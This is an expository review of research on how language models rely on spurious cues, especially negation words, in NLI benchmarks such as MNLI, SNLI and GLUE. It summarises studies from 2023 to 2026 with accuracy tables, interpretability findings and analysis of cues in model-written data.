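Large language models such as GPT-4 can answer a GLUE question from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on the task. They may still learn to associate "not" with contradiction from ordinary text during pretraining, from worked examples in the prompt, or from copies of the benchmark in their training data. Tests up to November 2026 suggest that these models can still exploit the wording of MNLI's hypotheses, but depend on it much less than the models of 2018 did. Many of their remaining errors with negation come from answering as if the "not" were absent.

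Large language models still learn spurious cues when they are fine-tuned. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues in training data, for example by adding "honestly" more often to restaurant reviews with higher ratings. BERT's accuracy was 63% when the test reviews followed this pattern and 36% when they reversed it. Larger models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, were not reliably more robust.

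### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested prompted models on the MNLI pairs to which Hossain and colleagues had added "not". GPT-3 got 35.9% right, close to chance. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, got 54.8%, and 62.5% when the researchers told it in the prompt that the question required reasoning about negation. The higher score is about as good as that of fine-tuned BERT, which got 63.9%.

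GPT-3's poor result is weak evidence about how it handles negation, because models of its kind did about as badly on ordinary NLI. In a simpler test, models completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and larger versions of the open model GPT-Neo gave wrong answers like "painkiller" more often than smaller ones. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT had done well in a small trial.

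Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested six possible shortcuts. Three concern word overlap and use pairs from HANS, in which the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, an unbroken stretch of it, or a complete clause. For the other three, they altered 3,000 pairs from MNLI's development set:

- For negation, they adapted the test by Naik and colleagues and added one of six phrases to the end of the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red" or "and no square is a circle".
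- For position, they added a phrase without negation, such as "and red is red", five times at the start or end of either sentence.
- For style, they had a program rewrite the premise in the language of the Bible.

The table gives accuracy when the prompt asked only for an answer and when it asked the model to reason step by step first.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary pairs | Negation | Position | Ordinary pairs, with reasoning | Negation, with reasoning |
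|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 81.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 60.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 64.7 | 51.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 49.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 69.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 40.0 | 32.8 | 34.7 | 48.9 | 39.1 |

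When the models answered without reasoning, the negated phrases lowered accuracy by 12 points on average, and the phrases without negation lowered it by 9. So, as in the original tautology test, most of the drop occurred even without negation. Negation made the most difference for GPT-4, which lost 31 points on the negation test and 18 on the position test. For every other model, the two losses were within four points of each other. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contained a negated phrase, as expected if it used negation as a shortcut.

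One of the six phrases, "and history never change", is not a tautology, so a careful reader could judge that a hypothesis containing it is not entailed. This could explain at most about six points of GPT-4's drop, because only a third of the pairs are entailments and only a sixth of those contain this phrase.

Yuan and colleagues' figures for negation hardly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Reasoning raised the average score on the negation test by six points, but it also raised the score on ordinary pairs by five, so the average drop from ordinary pairs to the negation test only shrank from 12.4 to 11.5 points. Gemini Pro's drop shrank from 23 points to 8, while Mistral's grew from 11 to 23.

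Examples in the prompt can make this worse. With three solved MNLI pairs and no step-by-step reasoning, the average drop on the negation test grew to 16 points. The effect was larger for word overlap. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs rose from 69.5% to 93.3%, so it was answering "entailment" more often in general. With HANS examples instead of MNLI ones, it got 90.3% of the non-entailed pairs right.

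Yuan and colleagues also added the negated phrases to sentences from SST-2. Accuracy fell by four points on average, and the models labeled more of the sentences negative. This is consistent with the models using "not" as a shortcut to a negative label, but the study did not include a comparison with phrases that lack a negation.

### Newer models on MNLI

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer models: Qwen3.8-27B, two sizes of OLMo 3, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. They deleted words from the sentences, as Talman and colleagues had done with RoBERTa in 2022, and asked why the models kept so much of their accuracy. A model might use cues in the remaining words or remember the example from pretraining.

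Their main measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on full text − chance).

Without the premise, six of the models kept between 17% and 39% of their above-chance accuracy. The larger OLMo 3 kept the most. It scores 89.3% on full MNLI pairs, so it labels about 55% of the hypotheses correctly without seeing a premise. In 2018, fastText reached 53.9% after training on MNLI's labelled hypotheses. A prompted model can therefore label hypotheses alone about as accurately as a classifier trained to do so, although some of its accuracy may come from knowledge of which statements are plausible.

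A prompted model can also miss cues that are in a dataset. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two versions of Google's Gemma were given only the hypotheses and had F1 scores of 21 to 29, below the 33 expected from guessing. The paper presents this as evidence that the dataset resists simple artifacts. But a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever it has no premise would also score below 33. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone would be a better test.

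OLMo 3 is unlikely to owe its result to having memorized the benchmark. Its pretraining data are public, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of them for 13-word sequences from MNLI. They found matches for 21% of the premises, which come from published sources, but for only 18 of 448 long hypotheses. A copy of the benchmark would have contained both. The open models also did no better on altered pairs whose premise was in the data than on other altered pairs. The search would miss reworded copies, and nobody outside the companies can run it for GPT-4o or Grok.

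To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote the hypotheses. They wrote one set by following MNLI's instructions and imitating its examples, and another in which they had to avoid the best-known cues, including negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

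| | MNLI style (168 pairs) | Without known cues (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions that contain a negation word | 39% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Accuracy of the eight models on full sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

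When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes "not", "no" and "never" along with other function words, all seven models tested this way kept less of their accuracy on those pairs. Since the pairs were new to every model, the pattern must come from how people, or models imitating them, write hypotheses for MNLI.

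This is good evidence that current models can use such cues, but a model that reads a sentence without nouns has little other information to use. The cues can't matter much on full sentences, because each model scored only one to five points higher on the MNLI-style pairs, and that gap may have other causes, such as the greater length of the hypotheses without cues. The pairs were also easy, and most had a label from only one volunteer.

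Results on MNLI itself support the same conclusion. The larger OLMo 3 correctly labels 93.6% of the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve and 87.4% of the rest. The best model in Gururangan and colleagues' study scored 87.6% and 64.1% on a similar split. The gap has shrunk from more than 23 points to about six, and hard or mislabelled pairs may account for part of what remains.

Negation words still seem to matter more in MNLI than in Adversarial NLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all adverbs, a class that includes "not" and "never", the four open models kept 73–77% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 82–84% on Adversarial NLI. Deleting nouns reduced accuracy far more on Adversarial NLI than on MNLI. As in the earlier experiment with RoBERTa, these results don't show whether the models use negation as a shortcut or interpret it correctly.

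With nouns removed, Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, kept about as much accuracy on Adversarial NLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%). Every other model kept at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on Adversarial NLI. This could mean reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's cues. But on the new pairs, Grok showed the same preference for MNLI style as the other models, and it is a single model, tested on 400 examples per task.

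### Missing knowledge or a competing shortcut?

A model may get a negated sentence wrong because it fails to process "not", or because a stronger association overrides the negation. To find out which, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model should rank "mammal" above "frog", and the reverse when "not" is removed.

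The models chose correctly in 92–97% of cases without the negation but only 45–58% with it, where chance is 50%. Yet adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs. It usually made "frog" less likely relative to "mammal", but often not by enough to make the model choose correctly.

Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention modules, the parts of a network that carry information between words, from a middle or late layer onwards. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. The disabled modules had been promoting words that often go with "amphibian", regardless of the "not". This tendency seems to form early in pretraining. Across successive saved copies of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then partly recovered.

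A competing shortcut therefore explains only part of the problem, since about a third of the answers remained wrong even at the layer that worked best on those prompts. The shortcut also differs from the one in MNLI, where a model reacts too readily to "not" and answers "contradiction". Here, the model reacts too weakly to the negation and gives the answer that would be right without it.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same weakness in commercial models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. For six open models, the figure ranged from 37% to 71%. People rarely ask such questions, and a model might treat the "not" as a typing error, so these rates probably overstate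 how often it would misread a negation in ordinary text.

The model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in that answer. In four open models, Yoon and colleagues found parts that respond to the negation by weakening the original answer and promoting a default answer of the same type, such as "Paris" for a city. These parts were also active when the model failed, but less strongly. In one of them, attention to the words that point to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases and from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the response of selected neurons corrected about 41% of the failures.

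Zhou and colleagues think models mainly build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" brings up "solid", while Yoon and colleagues emphasise that models suppress the original answer. Both found that the models register the negation but that other associations often outweigh it. This evidence comes from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so it is only a guess that GPT-5.6 Luna fails for the same reason.

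Other recent tests of negation resemble GLUE even less. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. None of this work measures whether prompted models use sentence length or reflexive pronouns as cues for a label.

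### Cues in data that language models write

Language models now also write training and test data, which can create new cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then fine-tuned BERT on those hypotheses alone.

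| Writer | Accuracy of hypothesis-only BERT | Telltale words for entailment | For neutral | For contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 72% | "Humans", "least" | "tall", "sad" | "sleeping", "Nobody" |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | "There", "outdoors" | "may", "could" | "sitting", "not" |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | "People", "outdoors" | "Someone", "trying" | "celebrity", "actually" |
| GPT-4 | 96% | "outdoors", "individual" | "friends", "enjoying" | "swimming", "pool" |

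The models were more repetitive than the workers. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. The phrase usually contradicts the caption because hardly anyone in SNLI's photo captions is swimming. A simple classifier needed only ten words to label more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly. On the workers' hypotheses, the same method was barely better than always guessing the most common label.

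Proebsting and Poliak note that both people and language models use negation in contradictions, but of the three models, only Mistral produced data in which negation is a prominent strong cue. "Not" occurs 8,068 times in Mistral's data, 94% of them in contradictions. The ten most frequent telltale words for contradiction in GPT-4's and Llama's data include no ordinary negation word. The closest is "alone", in GPT-4's data. Removing "not" would therefore leave the strongest cues in GPT-4's data in place.

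Some words that give away the label, such as "There" and "couch", also appear in the instructions' examples, so the models may have copied them from there. But the similarities to human writing go beyond these words. A BERT model trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% of the workers' own. Either GPT-4 writes as crowd workers do, only more predictably, or it had learned from SNLI itself. Its hypotheses shared few words with the workers' hypotheses for the same premises, which is evidence against simple copying.

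Proebsting and Poliak studied unfiltered output from models that are now old. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' new examples, a plain instruction was enough to keep GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick from using negation in contradictions. But the classifier that scored only 41.9% on those hypotheses had learned its cues from MNLI, so it would not detect a new cue such as GPT-4's mentions of swimming pools. Finding one would require training a classifier on the new hypotheses, and 148 are too few for that.

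### What a high GLUE score can show now

Researchers still use GLUE to study small fine-tuned networks and to test methods that search for shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava, for instance, ran their search on MNLI and SST-2 in 2026 because other work had already described many of the cues there. But GLUE has little value left for ranking strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small network from 2019, for comparison. It scored 87.8% on MNLI, ahead of GPT-4o at 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 74.2%, but few people would conclude that it understands English better than those two models.

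RoBERTa has an advantage because its training on MNLI's labels taught it the dataset's boundary between "neutral" and the other answers. A prompted model has to infer this boundary from one sentence of instructions. Muse Glimmer scored only 67.2% on MNLI but 98.0% on the new pairs without known cues, where the volunteers had agreed with every label. A low MNLI score can therefore reflect a different interpretation of the task or a bias towards one answer.

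A high score is just as ambiguous, because a model can get it by working out what follows from the premise, by exploiting cues in the hypothesis, or by doing both. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore recommend that anyone reporting how well a model handles altered NLI text also report a hypothesis-only analysis and, where possible, results on examples written after the model's training data were collected.
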